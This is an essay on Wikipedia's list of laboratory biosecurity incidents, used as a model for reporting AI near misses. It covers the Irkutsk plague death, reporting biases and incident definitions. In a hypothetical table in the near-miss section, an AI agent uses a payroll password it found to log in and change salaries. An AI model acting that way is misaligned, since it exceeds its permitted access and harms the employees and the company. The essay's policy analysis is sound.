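# The List of Laboratory Biosecurity Incidents as a Model for Reporting AI Near Misses

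## What is the List of Laboratory Biosecurity Incidents, and why compare it with AI reporting?

The List of Laboratory Biosecurity Incidents is a Wikipedia table of accidents with dangerous microbes in and around laboratories. It has just under 60 rows. In the oldest, from 1903, a laboratory worker in the United States with an open wound on her finger dissected an infected guinea pig and caught glanders, a bacterial disease mainly of horses. The newest is about a death in Siberia in the autumn of 2026.

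The Siberian row gives a year, a country (Russia) and, under "pathogen", pneumonic plague, which is the disease rather than the bacterium that causes it, *Yersinia pestis*. According to the two-sentence description, Darya Shipilova, a researcher at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Institute, told colleagues in September that she had accidentally broken a test tube of live plague bacteria while collecting samples, and she later went into hospital and died. The footnotes cite three news stories from 4 and 5 October.

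### The death in Irkutsk

The death itself is not in dispute. Reuters reported on 5 October that a 28-year-old worker at the institute had fallen ill and died, and that the authorities had quarantined her contacts. The Straits Times ran the dispatch as *Dozens quarantined in Siberia after plague institute lab worker dies* (2026). *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026), Meduza's translation of reporting by the regional outlet People of Baikal, gives the dates. Shipilova went into hospital on 29 September and died on the night of 1–2 October in Shelekhov, a town outside Irkutsk. The authorities then isolated about 200 people.

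The cause of her death is much less clear. On the first day, The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026) gave the cause as plague, based on media reports and a statement by a regional leader. According to Kanchwala's *Who Is Darya Shipilova?* (2026), the governor of neighbouring Buryatia called it plague, while Rospotrebnadzor, the federal health watchdog, called it pneumonia of unknown origin. Meduza reported that pro-government outlets took down their plague stories almost immediately.

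Rospotrebnadzor also said that tests on Shipilova's body had found no microorganisms connected with her work, and that the institute had recorded no accidents with pathogens. By 8 October the regional governor, Igor Kobzev, had declared the episode over. According to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026), he attributed the death to community-acquired pneumonia, meaning pneumonia caught outside hospital. Kommersant reported the same day, in *В Иркутской области не выявили аварийных ситуаций в противочумном институте* (2026), that officials had found no accidents at the institute. Nearly 5,000 samples had come back clear. But the authorities had still not said definitively whether plague could have caused the death, Reuters reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Checks Following Siberian Plague Lab Death Are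 Complete* (2026).

The whole Wikipedia row depends on the broken test tube, which is the least supported detail. The story came from reports that cited unnamed sources close to the regional security services, according to Open Magazine's *WHO Says Russia Reports No Plague Cases in Irkutsk* (2026), and Reuters treated it as a social media rumour. Judging by the headline of Radio Svoboda's *Версия с разбитой пробиркой маловероятна*, experts thought it unlikely. However, Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*, searched scientific records and found that a D.N. Shipilova from the institute had co-authored research on *Yersinia pestis* earlier in the year. This makes an exposure at work plausible but doesn't show that one happened.

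The official account also has weaknesses. Kobzev had first attributed the quarantine at the Shelekhov hospital to "a particularly dangerous infection", and the authorities opened a criminal investigation into safety failures, according to *Mystery in Siberia* (Gefen, 2026). The World Health Organization (WHO) asked Russia which pathogen had prompted the measures and what had caused the pneumonia. It also asked about media reports that a second employee had pneumonia. Officials in Russia have also denied laboratory accidents before. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but American scientists later traced them to a plume of spores from a military research facility. None of this proves that the cause was plague. A fair row in the list would record the death as certain, the cause as disputed and the test tube as hearsay.

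The actual row omits the dispute, the exact date of death, the 200 contacts and WHO's questions. The larger gap for anyone who runs a laboratory is the lack of lessons, because the row has no account of how the tube broke, if it did, or of what the institute changed afterwards. The volunteers are hardly to blame, since the Russian authorities had published no such information by 8 October. Rows are more useful when investigators publish their findings. The row on a 2021 coronavirus infection at Academia Sinica, a research academy in Taipei, includes inadequate protective equipment, mistakes in the use of safety cabinets and poor training, as well as a fine of NT$150,000.

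### Incident, harm event and near miss

Irkutsk is also a useful test of some basic terms. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have done so. It is a harm event if harm occurred and a near miss if it did not, although specialists disagree about how remote the possibility of harm can be before an event stops counting. A laboratory-acquired infection is one that someone catches through laboratory work. Containment is the set of barriers, such as sealed cabinets, filtered air and protective clothing, that keep a microbe from reaching staff or anyone outside.

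It is unclear which of these terms fits the Irkutsk case, because key facts are missing. If Shipilova died of plague caught from a tube she broke, or from another laboratory exposure that nobody noticed, the event was a harm event and her illness was a laboratory-acquired infection. If she broke a tube but died of an unrelated pneumonia, the breakage was a near miss, and her death was a coincidence that drew attention to it. If no tube broke and she fell ill in town, there was no laboratory incident, and the entry should be removed from the list.

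An editor working only from newspapers can't choose between these, but the institute could probably rule some out in an afternoon from its own logbooks and test results.

### Who keeps the list

Wikipedia volunteers add and correct the list's entries. Anyone can edit, but Wikipedia requires a published source, so a technician who saw an accident cannot add it based only on her own account. Laboratories and regulators do not report to the list, and its editors have no right to inspect buildings or see medical files. They rely on news reports and journal articles, so the list's coverage depends on what journalists and scientists publish.

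The list covers infections of laboratory staff, releases of lethal pathogens, containment failures during transport, careless disposal of contaminated waste and escaped laboratory animals. Its editors say at the top that it doesn't include every reported laboratory-acquired infection. The title is slightly misleading, since specialists usually use "biosafety" for preventing accidents and "biosecurity" for preventing theft and deliberate misuse, and almost every entry is an accident. The main exception is the entry on the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States.

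Wikipedia's list is not a form of industry self-regulation, in which the members of a trade write their own safety standards, check whether members keep to them and act against those who don't. A leading example of self-regulation is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own program, which Canadian producers started in 1985 and which has since spread to 67 countries. Wikipedia's list has no standards, checks or enforcement, and the laboratories on it did not set it up or promise anything through it.

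Laboratories did not write the list, so it does not prove that an industry can police itself. This matters for AI because if laboratories had regulated themselves well, that would be some reason to let AI companies do the same. A good public list would show only that outsiders can find out about failures without the companies' help.

### Three kinds of record

The list is a public incident list, one of three kinds of record found in both laboratory biosecurity and AI. Outsiders compile this kind of list from published sources, and nobody has a duty to report to it. The second kind is voluntary reporting, in which those involved report or disclose what happened without being legally required to. The third is mandatory reporting, in which a law requires the report, names who must receive it and sets penalties for failing to send it.

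| | Public incident list | Voluntary reporting | Mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that an event goes in | Outside editors, going by what others have published | The person or organisation involved | The law sets the test, and the organisation is usually the first to apply it |
| Who sees it | Everyone | Whomever the reporter chooses, from a professional body to the whole public | The recipient that the law names, usually a regulator, which may publish a summary or nothing |
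| What follows from silence | Nothing for the organisation; readers never learn of the event | No legal penalty; others in the field miss the lesson | A penalty, if the regulator finds out |

Laboratories have long experience with voluntary reporting. After Sulkin and Pike published data in 1951 on viral infections caught in laboratories, the American Public Health Association set up a standing committee on laboratory infections and accidents. The committee kept a file of cases it learned about from the public and through private communications. Such a file can include cases that newspapers wouldn't report, such as a mild infection that a scientist mentions in a letter to a colleague. But it includes only what people choose to send, and an institution can withhold a case that embarrasses it.

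In principle, mandatory systems, which Canada and the United States both have for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, remove that choice. But somebody inside the laboratory still has to notice the event, recognise that it meets the legal test and report it. According to Rospotrebnadzor, the Irkutsk institute recorded no accidents. If an accident did happen there, a legal duty to report would have failed at the first step, and the regulator's file would look the same as one for a laboratory that had no accidents.

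Something similar happened at the international level, when WHO sent Russia a verification request under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that obliges states to share information about public health risks. According to Open Magazine, Russia replied that Irkutsk region had recently registered no cases of plague. That answer left open what had caused the pneumonia. The treaty has no fine for an incomplete answer, so in that respect it falls short of fully mandatory reporting.

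The public list has an advantage here because it can include Irkutsk even though the institute, the regional governor and the federal watchdog all denied that there had been an accident. Neither a voluntary nor a mandatory reporting system could have produced that row, because both depend on someone inside the institution to report. The drawback of this independence is that the row states an unconfirmed story as fact, and no one with access to the evidence has a duty to correct it.

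### The question for AI

AI failures, like laboratory accidents, are hard to count because they often happen on private premises, where the staff know first and outsiders may never know. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own, for example by running code or using websites. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts. When a frontier developer's agent does something dangerous in a test and an engineer stops it in time, the developer may hold the only evidence. AI incidents are easier to record in one way, because software can log an agent's actions automatically, while a broken test tube goes unrecorded unless someone writes it down.

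Events like these, in which nobody was harmed, are the most important for a safety record to include and the least likely to appear in a list built from news reports. Most rows on the laboratory list describe events that caused harm, but a few describe near misses. In 2014, eight mice, some possibly infected with SARS or H1N1 influenza, escaped primary containment at the University of North Carolina, and staff quickly recovered them inside the laboratory. A Hungarian laboratory worker was exposed to Ebola in an accident in 2018 but never developed symptoms. These rows show that a public list can include near misses once somebody has published them, but they don't show how many went unpublished.

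Can AI developers and regulators use a record modeled on this list to learn about failures before those failures cause harm? The question is pressing in late 2026 because developers have disclosed a number of AI incidents, largely deciding for themselves what to disclose and how, while legislators are still deciding which events companies must report. If the first rules leave out near misses, adding them later will probably be harder because companies will have built their internal reporting around the narrower requirement.

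## How does an accident reach the public list, and which accidents never do?

An accident reaches Wikipedia's list in four steps: somebody notices it, somebody tells others about it, a journalist or scientific journal publishes it, and a volunteer adds it to the table and other volunteers let it stand. If half of the remaining accidents were lost at each step, only one in sixteen would reach the list. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the table and researchers' compilations give some idea of where accidents drop out.

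### Noticing an accident and telling someone

Many laboratory infections start without an obvious accident such as a broken test tube. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) cites an earlier review that found no direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections. One of the paper's examples is Janet Parker, who in 1978 became the last person on record to die of smallpox. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham who worked a floor above a smallpox laboratory and seems never to have entered it. How the virus reached her is still unknown.

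Nobody could have overlooked Parker's illness, but a mild infection may leave no trace except antibodies in the blood. One row of the list covers a virus laboratory in Ibadan, Nigeria, where researchers monitored 22 staff between 1963 and 1977. Three developed antibodies to Orungo virus, two to chikungunya and two to Rift Valley fever, all without recognised illness. Most laboratories don't test their staff this way, so they would have had nothing to report.

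Exposures can also be discovered late and indirectly. *Occupational Laboratory Exposures to Burkholderia pseudomallei in the United States* (2025) covers exposures to the bacterium that causes melioidosis, a serious tropical infection. Health officials often discover these exposures while investigating a patient with the disease, by which time technicians may already have handled the patient's samples without special precautions.

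Whether anyone notices a laboratory infection depends partly on how common the disease is outside the laboratory. The 2021 coronavirus infection at Academia Sinica stood out because Taiwan had no confirmed local cases at the time, and genetic sequencing then matched the virus to a strain in the laboratory. In a city where Covid was widespread, the same infection would probably have been mistaken for one caught in the community. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, a review for *The Lancet Microbe*, give this difficulty as one reason published counts are too low. A Dutch case from 2022 was discovered only because the authorities routinely tested the sewage of a vaccine plant and found poliovirus in it. Tests of the employees then identified one who was shedding the virus, though it remains unclear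 how the person caught it.

Someone who notices an accident may have good reasons not to report it. Manheim and Lewis mention that individual workers get blamed, laboratories fear reprimands and lost funding, and governments that sponsor the research can be embarrassed.

The best evidence of how few laboratory infections become public overall comes from an anonymous Belgian survey that Manheim and Lewis describe. It asked about infections in research and clinical laboratories from 2007 to 2012. Before the survey, only three Belgian laboratory-acquired infections were publicly known. Respondents reported 74 to 95 more, of which 19 to 26 involved dangerous pathogens such as those causing tuberculosis, brucellosis and rabies. If they answered accurately, only 3 or 4 percent of the infections they knew about had become public. The true share is probably even lower, since workers couldn't report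 infections they never noticed.

### Getting into print

News editors look for a death, a cover-up or some sign of negligence. In 2004 three laboratory workers at Boston University caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, from a dangerous strain that they thought was harmless. The case made the news because the university had broken the law by reporting it late. Manheim and Lewis doubt that the press would have covered it otherwise. So a laboratory that reports an infection promptly and fixes the problem is less likely to end up on a public list than one that hides it.

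Medical journals instead publish cases that teach doctors something new. A worker's cowpox infection in 2010 was the first of its kind in an American laboratory, so it was described in a journal article and later added to the list. A needlestick involving a familiar bacterium is much harder to publish.

Accidents also become public when outsiders ask for the records. The Sunshine Project, a defunct campaign group, asked many American universities for their records from 2003 onwards. Only a fraction of the requests succeeded, but those that did account for many of the cases that Manheim and Lewis could describe in detail. The United States looks so accident-prone in every compilation partly because it does a great deal of research on dangerous pathogens, and partly because its laws let campaigners and reporters demand documents.

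An official document can contain too little detail to tell readers much, even if a Wikipedia editor could cite it. Some of the 71 events that Manheim and Lewis list come from US government reports to Congress on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. About 16 of the 71 have no named location. An entry might say only that one person somewhere in the United States caught *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes brucellosis, in 2007.

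The list depends heavily on the press. Its footnotes contain 80 references, a few of them duplicates. By a rough sorting, 48 are to newspapers, broadcasters, magazines and news sites, 20 to academic articles or books, 11 to government documents and one to a press release. Several of the news stories are about official investigations, so governments contribute more than the 11 suggests, but official documents usually reached the list only after a journalist found them interesting.

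### Why 2014 looks so dangerous

On 23 November 2026 the table had 58 rows. Twenty-five involve the United States, one of which also involves 17 other countries. Seven rows date from 2014, more than from any other year, and none date from 2023, 2024 or 2025.

Laboratories were probably not unusually careless in 2014. Five of that year's entries on the list are American, and three of those concern federal laboratories. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta may have exposed 75 colleagues to live anthrax. The CDC had also sent another government laboratory flu samples contaminated with H5N1, a highly dangerous bird flu. In July, workers found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health. The agencies involved investigated and published their findings.

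The 2014 scandals prompted reporters to look for more accidents, and their stories added entries for earlier years as well as 2014. *USA Today* investigated American high-security laboratories in 2015, and the list cites it for the escape of *Burkholderia pseudomallei* at a primate centre near New Orleans, which infected monkeys. *USA Today* is probably also the source for the escaped mice in North Carolina. Its other stories from 2014 and 2015 are the source for a 2010 release of swine fever and the army's shipments of live anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. A related story in a Wisconsin newspaper is the source for a 2013 needle accident with H5N1 in Milwaukee. In Britain, a December 2014 investigation by *The Guardian* is the source for a 2012 entry about anthrax samples that a government laboratory had mailed by mistake.

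The scandals and investigations of 2014 and 2015 also exposed most of the list's near misses. By a rough count, eleven of the 58 rows describe events in which nobody fell ill or was injured, and seven of those became public during that period. Near misses rarely get onto the list outside such periods of scrutiny.

The empty years are no more reliable as a guide to safety. Canada alone confirmed 63 exposure incidents in 2023 (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*) and 71 in 2024 (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*). Some of the gap may close, since accidents can be added to the list long after they happen. A Soviet smallpox outbreak of 1971 became widely known only in 2002. In September 2025, an editor consulted the source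 for a 2014 Ebola infection in Sierra Leone. An editor consulted the source for the row on Academia Sinica, in Taiwan, on 7 October 2026, five days after the death in Irkutsk, which suggests that somebody added or rewrote that row because laboratory accidents were in the news again.

### What the editors add, and what they leave

Published accidents don't always get added to the list. In December 2023 someone used the list's talk page, where editors discuss changes, to suggest adding a chikungunya infection that the American news site The Intercept had reported. By late November 2026 it was still missing. So are William Boyles, Joel Willard and Albert Nickel, who died in separate accidents in the US biological weapons program at Fort Detrick, Maryland, between 1951 and 1964. Newspapers have covered their deaths, and Manheim and Lewis name all three. There is no sign that anyone decided to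 leave them out, but nobody has the job of adding them.

The selection is also inconsistent. The list includes the anthrax letters of 2001, which were a deliberate attack. The best argument for including them is that the FBI traced the anthrax to a government researcher's laboratory. The list also includes a 2019 gas explosion at Vector, a Russian virus research centre, although the centre said the room held no dangerous biological material.

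The list's inconsistent treatment of disputed outbreaks is harder to defend. H1N1 influenza reappeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 after about two decades' absence, in a form very close to strains from around 1950. The list includes this outbreak and fairly sets out the competing explanations: a laboratory escape, a vaccine trial that went wrong, or, as WHO concluded in 1978, probably no laboratory involvement. But it omits the 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people. That epidemic caused at least 100,000 human cases in Venezuela and Colombia and about 300 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) treats both as laboratory escapes. The 1995 virus matched a strain that local laboratories used to make diagnostic tests and showed almost none of the mutations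 that decades in the wild should have produced. However, related outbreaks after 2000, far from any suitable laboratory, led some of the scientists involved to reconsider whether the virus had escaped from one. An editor could reasonably include both epidemics with caveats or leave both out.

Decisions about which accidents to include can greatly change the total. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 laboratory leaks since 1901, with 702,267 deaths, and attribute more than 700,000 of those deaths to the 1977 influenza. Anyone who doubts that this outbreak came from a laboratory must exclude nearly all of the deaths.

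A row may stay in the table with missing or doubtful details. Two rows for infections in Texas in 2006, one with *Brucella* and one with Q fever, have no description, although the footnotes lead to press coverage of the case at Texas A&M University. A 2002 row on a fungus lists only an "incident in Japan." A German researcher's 2009 accident with Ebola is listed as an infection, but Manheim and Lewis record only that the researcher was exposed and received a vaccine. A reader who relied on the list would count this accident as a harm event, though it may have been only a near miss.

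The Beijing SARS row has a different problem, because it still gives an early version of events. It lists two researchers at China's disease control centre who caught the virus in separate incidents in 2004. Dhawan and colleagues describe two more cases, both students from the same institute who caught it and were in hospital in February. A joint report by China and WHO left the students out. WHO acknowledged their cases later in 2004, but more than two decades on, the Wikipedia row still doesn't include them.

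### How researchers' lists compare

Professional researchers have tried to compile a better list. Manheim and Lewis searched academic papers, government reports, books and news stories for events involving pathogens that could be used as weapons or cause pandemics. They included biological attacks as well as accidents. Their search was not systematic, and they present the result as a lower bound on the number of events. Their table also wrongly classes smallpox as a bacterium and puts Singapore in the United States.

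For *Case Investigations of Infectious Diseases Occurring in Workplaces, United States, 2006–2015*, Su, de Perio and colleagues (2019) searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and found 66 investigations. These included only three of Manheim and Lewis's 71 events: a brucellosis infection, the 2010 cowpox case and the 2009 death of the Chicago scientist Malcolm Casadaban from plague. Manheim and Lewis conclude that most cases never reach the academic literature.

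The figure of three out of 71 exaggerates the conclusion, because Su and colleagues considered only American workplaces over ten years. Roughly two dozen of the 71 events fall within those limits. The conclusion still holds, since three out of two dozen is only about one in eight.

A method ecologists use to estimate fish populations might also help estimate how many accidents are missing from every list. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later make a second catch. If few fish in the second catch carry marks, the lake must hold many more fish than either catch. The estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second catch.

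The method gives an implausibly low estimate when applied to accident lists. The Wikipedia list has 40 rows for 1976 to 2016, and 24 of them match events among the 71 in Manheim and Lewis's dataset. The formula gives 40 × 71 ÷ 24, or about 118 accidents worldwide in four decades. But the Belgian survey found 74 to 95 unreported infections in one small country in about five years.

The estimate fails because the method assumes that the two lists are independent and that every accident is equally likely to appear on them. Both lists draw on the same famous news stories, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A mild infection that only the victim and a supervisor know about has no chance of appearing on either. Differences in the lists' rules have the opposite effect, making the overlap too small and the estimate too high. None of the five American rows from 2014 appears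 in Manheim and Lewis's dataset, even though those accidents were widely reported, probably because the dataset leaves out unconfirmed exposures. A small overlap between lists is good evidence that many accidents remain unseen, but it can't be used to work out how many.

The *Lancet Microbe* review counted infected people instead of events. Blacksell and colleagues searched PubMed and several biosafety databases and found 94 reports of laboratory-acquired infections in 309 people, eight of whom died. Nine online reports supplied 166 of the 309 cases. One *Salmonella* outbreak among students and staff of laboratories in 38 US states accounts for 109. *Salmonella* caused more than half of the infections in the review, and one of those patients died. The Wikipedia list has no row for these infections, evidently because its editors are more interested in Ebola than in food poisoning.

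Blacksell and colleagues left out exposures that did not lead to infection, so their main count contains no near misses. Their separate table of 16 escapes does include some, as several of the escapes caused no known cases. They date one *Brucella* escape to 2018 but cite a 2015 newspaper article for it. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) mistakenly describes the 309 infected people as 309 incidents.

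The most practical compilation is the *Laboratory-Acquired Infection (LAI) Database* from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals. Anyone can search its published infections for a word such as "goggles" or "dengue". The entries record what the worker was doing and wearing, which makes them more useful for training than most Wikipedia rows. In *A map of laboratory-acquired infections*, Said (2022) plotted the entries up to 2016 and warned that they were only a fraction of all infections. ABSA International has since added newer cases, including one it announced of a veterinarian who caught B virus in 2021 after performing necropsies on two monkeys. The Wikipedia list doesn't have that case.

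ABSA restricted its database to infections that peer-reviewed journals had already published. When its members planned the database, they worried that letting laboratory workers submit their own accidents would bring legal liability, false reports and the possibility that infected people would enter their own details. The restriction made the entries more trustworthy, but it also excluded any infection that the journals had not published.

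These compilations can't simply be added together, because they count different things.

| Record | Years of events | What it counts | Events without infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia list | 1903–2026 | 58 rows, one of which covers at least 74 anthrax shipments | About a fifth of rows |
| Manheim and Lewis | 1975–2016 | 71 accidents and attacks with high-risk pathogens | Some, mainly confirmed exposures |
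| Blacksell and colleagues | 2000–2021 | 309 infected people, and separately 16 escapes | Only among the escapes |
| ABSA International | No fixed period | Laboratory-acquired infections in published articles | Rare |
| Dhawan and colleagues | 1901–2024 | 70 escapes, 56 of which led to cases in the community | Not counted separately |

### What the list does well

Despite its faults, the Wikipedia list is free, and a reader with no training in biology can read it in 15 minutes. It is also more international than comparable lists. More than half of its rows don't involve the United States, compared with about 20 of Manheim and Lewis's 71 events. It covers large escapes best, including 12 of the 16 in Blacksell and colleagues' review. The missing four are three releases of poliovirus linked to vaccine facilities and the *Brucella* escape with the impossible date.

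The list's other strength is that it can include accidents that officials deny, as with Irkutsk. The most important of these happened in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979, when workers at a Soviet military anthrax plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and failed to replace it. Dhawan and colleagues write that the machines then ran for several hours. Spores drifted over a ceramics factory and part of the city, and most of the people who fell ill lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant.

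To support their story about contaminated meat, Soviet officials falsified medical records, lied to families about how their relatives had died, and refused to let independent scientists investigate. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital files. The official toll was 66 deaths, witnesses put it at about 105, and the list gives approximately 100, with a note that the true number is unknown.

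Physical evidence eventually discredited the official story that the victims had eaten infected meat. Autopsies showed that they had inhaled the spores, and the pattern of cases pointed to the military plant. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted the accident 13 years after it happened.

Wikipedia's volunteers could write the row because pathologists, defectors, foreign scientists and reporters had already spent years establishing what happened. Those investigators had dozens of deaths to study. If the wind had carried the spores over empty fields, there would have been no autopsies and probably no row.

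## What counts as a near miss in a laboratory, and in AI?

In December 2021, the Wikipedia editors who maintain the list of laboratory biosecurity incidents couldn't agree on whether to include a ferret bite that happened in a laboratory but infected no one.

One side compared the bite to a near collision on the road. Drivers brake just in time every day, so a list of road accidents that included near collisions would be unmanageably long. The other side compared it to a mishap with a nuclear weapon, which matters because of what could have followed. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither exploded, but a history of nuclear accidents would still include them.

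The argument reflected a practical worry that a list of every bite, prick and spill would be too long to use. That worry is reasonable. The Intercept's *Accident With 1918 Pandemic Virus Raises Questions About Pathogen Research* (2022) draws on 18 years of incident reports to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which describe hundreds of accidents. The Wikipedia table has only 58 rows and still does not include a ferret bite.

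### A ferret in Manhattan

One of the NIH reports describes a different ferret, which bit a researcher at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York in September 2011. The bite went through two pairs of gloves and broke the skin of his thumb. Three days earlier, staff had infected the ferret with a recombinant strain of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed between 20 and 50 million people. A doctor gave the researcher a flu shot and an antiviral drug. The school sent him home for a week of unsupervised quarantine, and he did not fall ill.

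The experts who spoke to The Intercept disagreed much as the Wikipedia editors had. Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, thought the school had responded appropriately, but he too compared the event to a nuclear weapons accident and concluded that nobody should experiment with the virus. Simon Wain-Hobson of the Pasteur Institute in Paris said that even if the risk was only 0.1 percent, the consequences could have been "absolutely gigantic". Flu normally spreads through the air, however, and an NIH spokesperson said that an animal bite did not meet the definition of an exposure with a high risk of infection.

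A rough calculation explains both reactions. If the chance of infection is Wain-Hobson's one in a thousand, and one such infection in a hundred would start a pandemic that killed 20 million people, the bite's expected toll is 20,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 200 deaths. A near-collision between cars that had a one in ten chance of killing two people has an expected toll of 0.2 deaths. The editors' analogies depend on the chance that an infection starts a pandemic, but the one in a hundred is invented and nobody knows the true figure. If it were one in a million, the bite's expected toll would be 0.02 deaths, and the near-collision would be the more serious near miss.

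For most microbes, the car comparison is probably better, because an infected worker would be unlikely to start an epidemic. A list could therefore stay short by including near misses only when the pathogen could spread widely.

A long list might also be useful if its entries explained what went wrong. UCLA has published an account of a mouse infected with coxsackie B virus biting a researcher through a single pair of gloves. He changed the glove, finished the experiment and washed his hands 40 minutes to an hour after the bite. The university blamed distraction, had him write a procedure for handling infected animals, and advised him to consider wearing two pairs of gloves. Readers who compared this account with the one from Mount Sinai would learn that an animal can also bite through two pairs.

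### How many rows are near misses?

Eleven of the 58 rows in the Wikipedia list count as near misses if the term covers only incidents in which no person or animal fell ill or was injured. Six more rows describe escapes that sickened animals but no people, such as the 2007 leak of foot-and-mouth virus from a British laboratory, after which the authorities culled more than 2,000 animals. That makes 17 rows in which no person fell ill, or 18 with the gas explosion at Vector, which burned a worker but infected nobody. The Dutch polio case could be a nineteenth, because the list mentions an infection but no symptoms.

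The foot-and-mouth leak caused harm, whatever its effect on people, so eleven is the better count of near misses. Even that may be too high, because one of the eleven rows is about the forgotten smallpox vials found in 2014. The list doesn't record anyone dropping or opening them, so it is hard to say what event nearly caused harm.

### Four stages from hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the path to harm into four stages, a scheme that can classify the vials. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. It becomes a situation once the system is in an environment where it could cause that harm. A near miss is an event in which the system's interaction with its environment could have caused harm but did not, usually because of circumstances outside the system's control.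 A harm event is one in which the harm occurs.

Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues" because they are conditions, and keep "incident" for near misses and harm events. Under this scheme, the forgotten vials were a situation. In 2020, the safety regulator issued a notice about the training of staff who handled infected animals at the British government's Porton Down laboratories, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Dstl* (2024). That problem was also a situation, because an inspector can find poor training before an accident happens.

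Wei and Heim considered 22 industries, including biosecurity, but left biosecurity out of the nine they studied, so they did not try the scheme on laboratories. The scheme fits a needlestick well, and it also fits a hypothetical case in which a company asks an AI agent to tidy up a spreadsheet.

| Stage | Needlestick | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A laboratory keeps a live virus that can infect people through a wound | A model tends to use any password it comes across |
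| Situation | A technician holds a syringe of the virus next to a struggling mouse | The agent can read a folder in which someone has left the payroll password |
| Near miss | The needle pricks her thumb, but she does not catch the virus | The agent tries to log in to the payroll system, which blocks it |
| Harm event | She catches the virus | The login works, and the agent changes people's salaries |

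The needlestick is harder to classify in practice, because the technician may not know for some time which of the last two rows applies. Émilie Jaumain, a French laboratory worker, pricked her thumb during an experiment on mice infected with prions, the misfolded proteins that cause variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. She died of the disease in 2019, about a decade later. For years, her accident would have looked like a near miss. A record of near misses therefore needs a way to reclassify entries long after they are filed.

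The reverse problem arises when people wait to see whether they fall ill before they report an accident. A researcher at Washington University in St. Louis pricked herself with a needle and reported it only after she came down with chikungunya. If she had stayed well, the NIH would probably never have heard about the accident.

The AI agent's failed login has a more immediate result, but the reason it failed matters. The payroll system may never accept logins from AI agents, or the password may have happened to expire the day before. Both are near misses in Wei and Heim's scheme because the agent controlled neither. The expired password should worry the company more, because in that case the login failed only by luck.

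### The OECD's different vocabulary

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the same words differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal protections, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to one of those harms.

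Perset and Aranda explicitly classify near misses as hazards under these definitions. An OECD "incident" is therefore what Wei and Heim call a harm event. If a government used the OECD's wording to require companies to report AI incidents, it would exempt every near miss, perhaps unintentionally.

The OECD's category of hazard is also very broad. It covers the first three rows of the table, so it groups a tendency that testers notice in an unreleased model with an agent that comes within one login of changing people's pay. The word "plausibly" sets no minimum probability. Wei and Heim acknowledge that their terms conflict with the OECD's. Their terms are more useful for reporting, because it is easier to set a company a deadline for reporting an event than for reporting a condition that may have existed for months.

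However, the OECD has a subcategory, "serious AI hazard", for hazards that could plausibly lead to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or a disaster that overwhelms a community. It sorts near misses by the worst thing that could have followed, as the comparison with nuclear weapons does in the ferret dispute. Perset and Aranda describe all these definitions as preliminary and leave each country to decide which incidents and hazards to cover.

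### Contact with a pathogen

Laboratories can usually begin by asking whether anyone came into contact with the pathogen. Staff can check whether a needle broke the skin, whether the syringe held live virus, and whether that virus can infect people through a wound. Blood tests may later show whether an infection followed. Canadian law bases its reporting duty on this kind of contact with a pathogen, or on closeness to one. At Mount Sinai, people disagreed about how dangerous the ferret's bite was and what the school should have done, but not about whether the bite had broken the skin.

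AI has no agreed equivalent. One candidate is an agent reaching a system it has no permission to use. That works for the payroll example, but not for a chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice, because the chatbot never leaves the conversation it is supposed to be in. Another candidate is a harmful output reaching a person. This would cover the advice but not the agent, which might alter a database without showing anyone anything. Wei and Heim also include psychological manipulation and violations of civil liberties among the harms AI could cause, and neither has an obvious moment of contact. There is also no test, comparable to a blood test, that shows whether a chatbot's advice changed what somebody did.

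Researchers define AI incidents differently. Wei and Heim reviewed the literature and found that some definitions include near misses and others exclude them. Some cover only events after a model's release. One includes worrying evaluation results, and another includes events in which AI brought a benefit.

A poorly written definition can exempt serious events from a reporting rule. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that exempted companies from announcing thefts of encrypted data, on the assumption that thieves couldn't read it. Companies then didn't disclose thefts even when the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed the loophole went on to receive about 13 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. AI companies could similarly avoid reporting serious events if the definition exempted, for example, anything that happened during a test.

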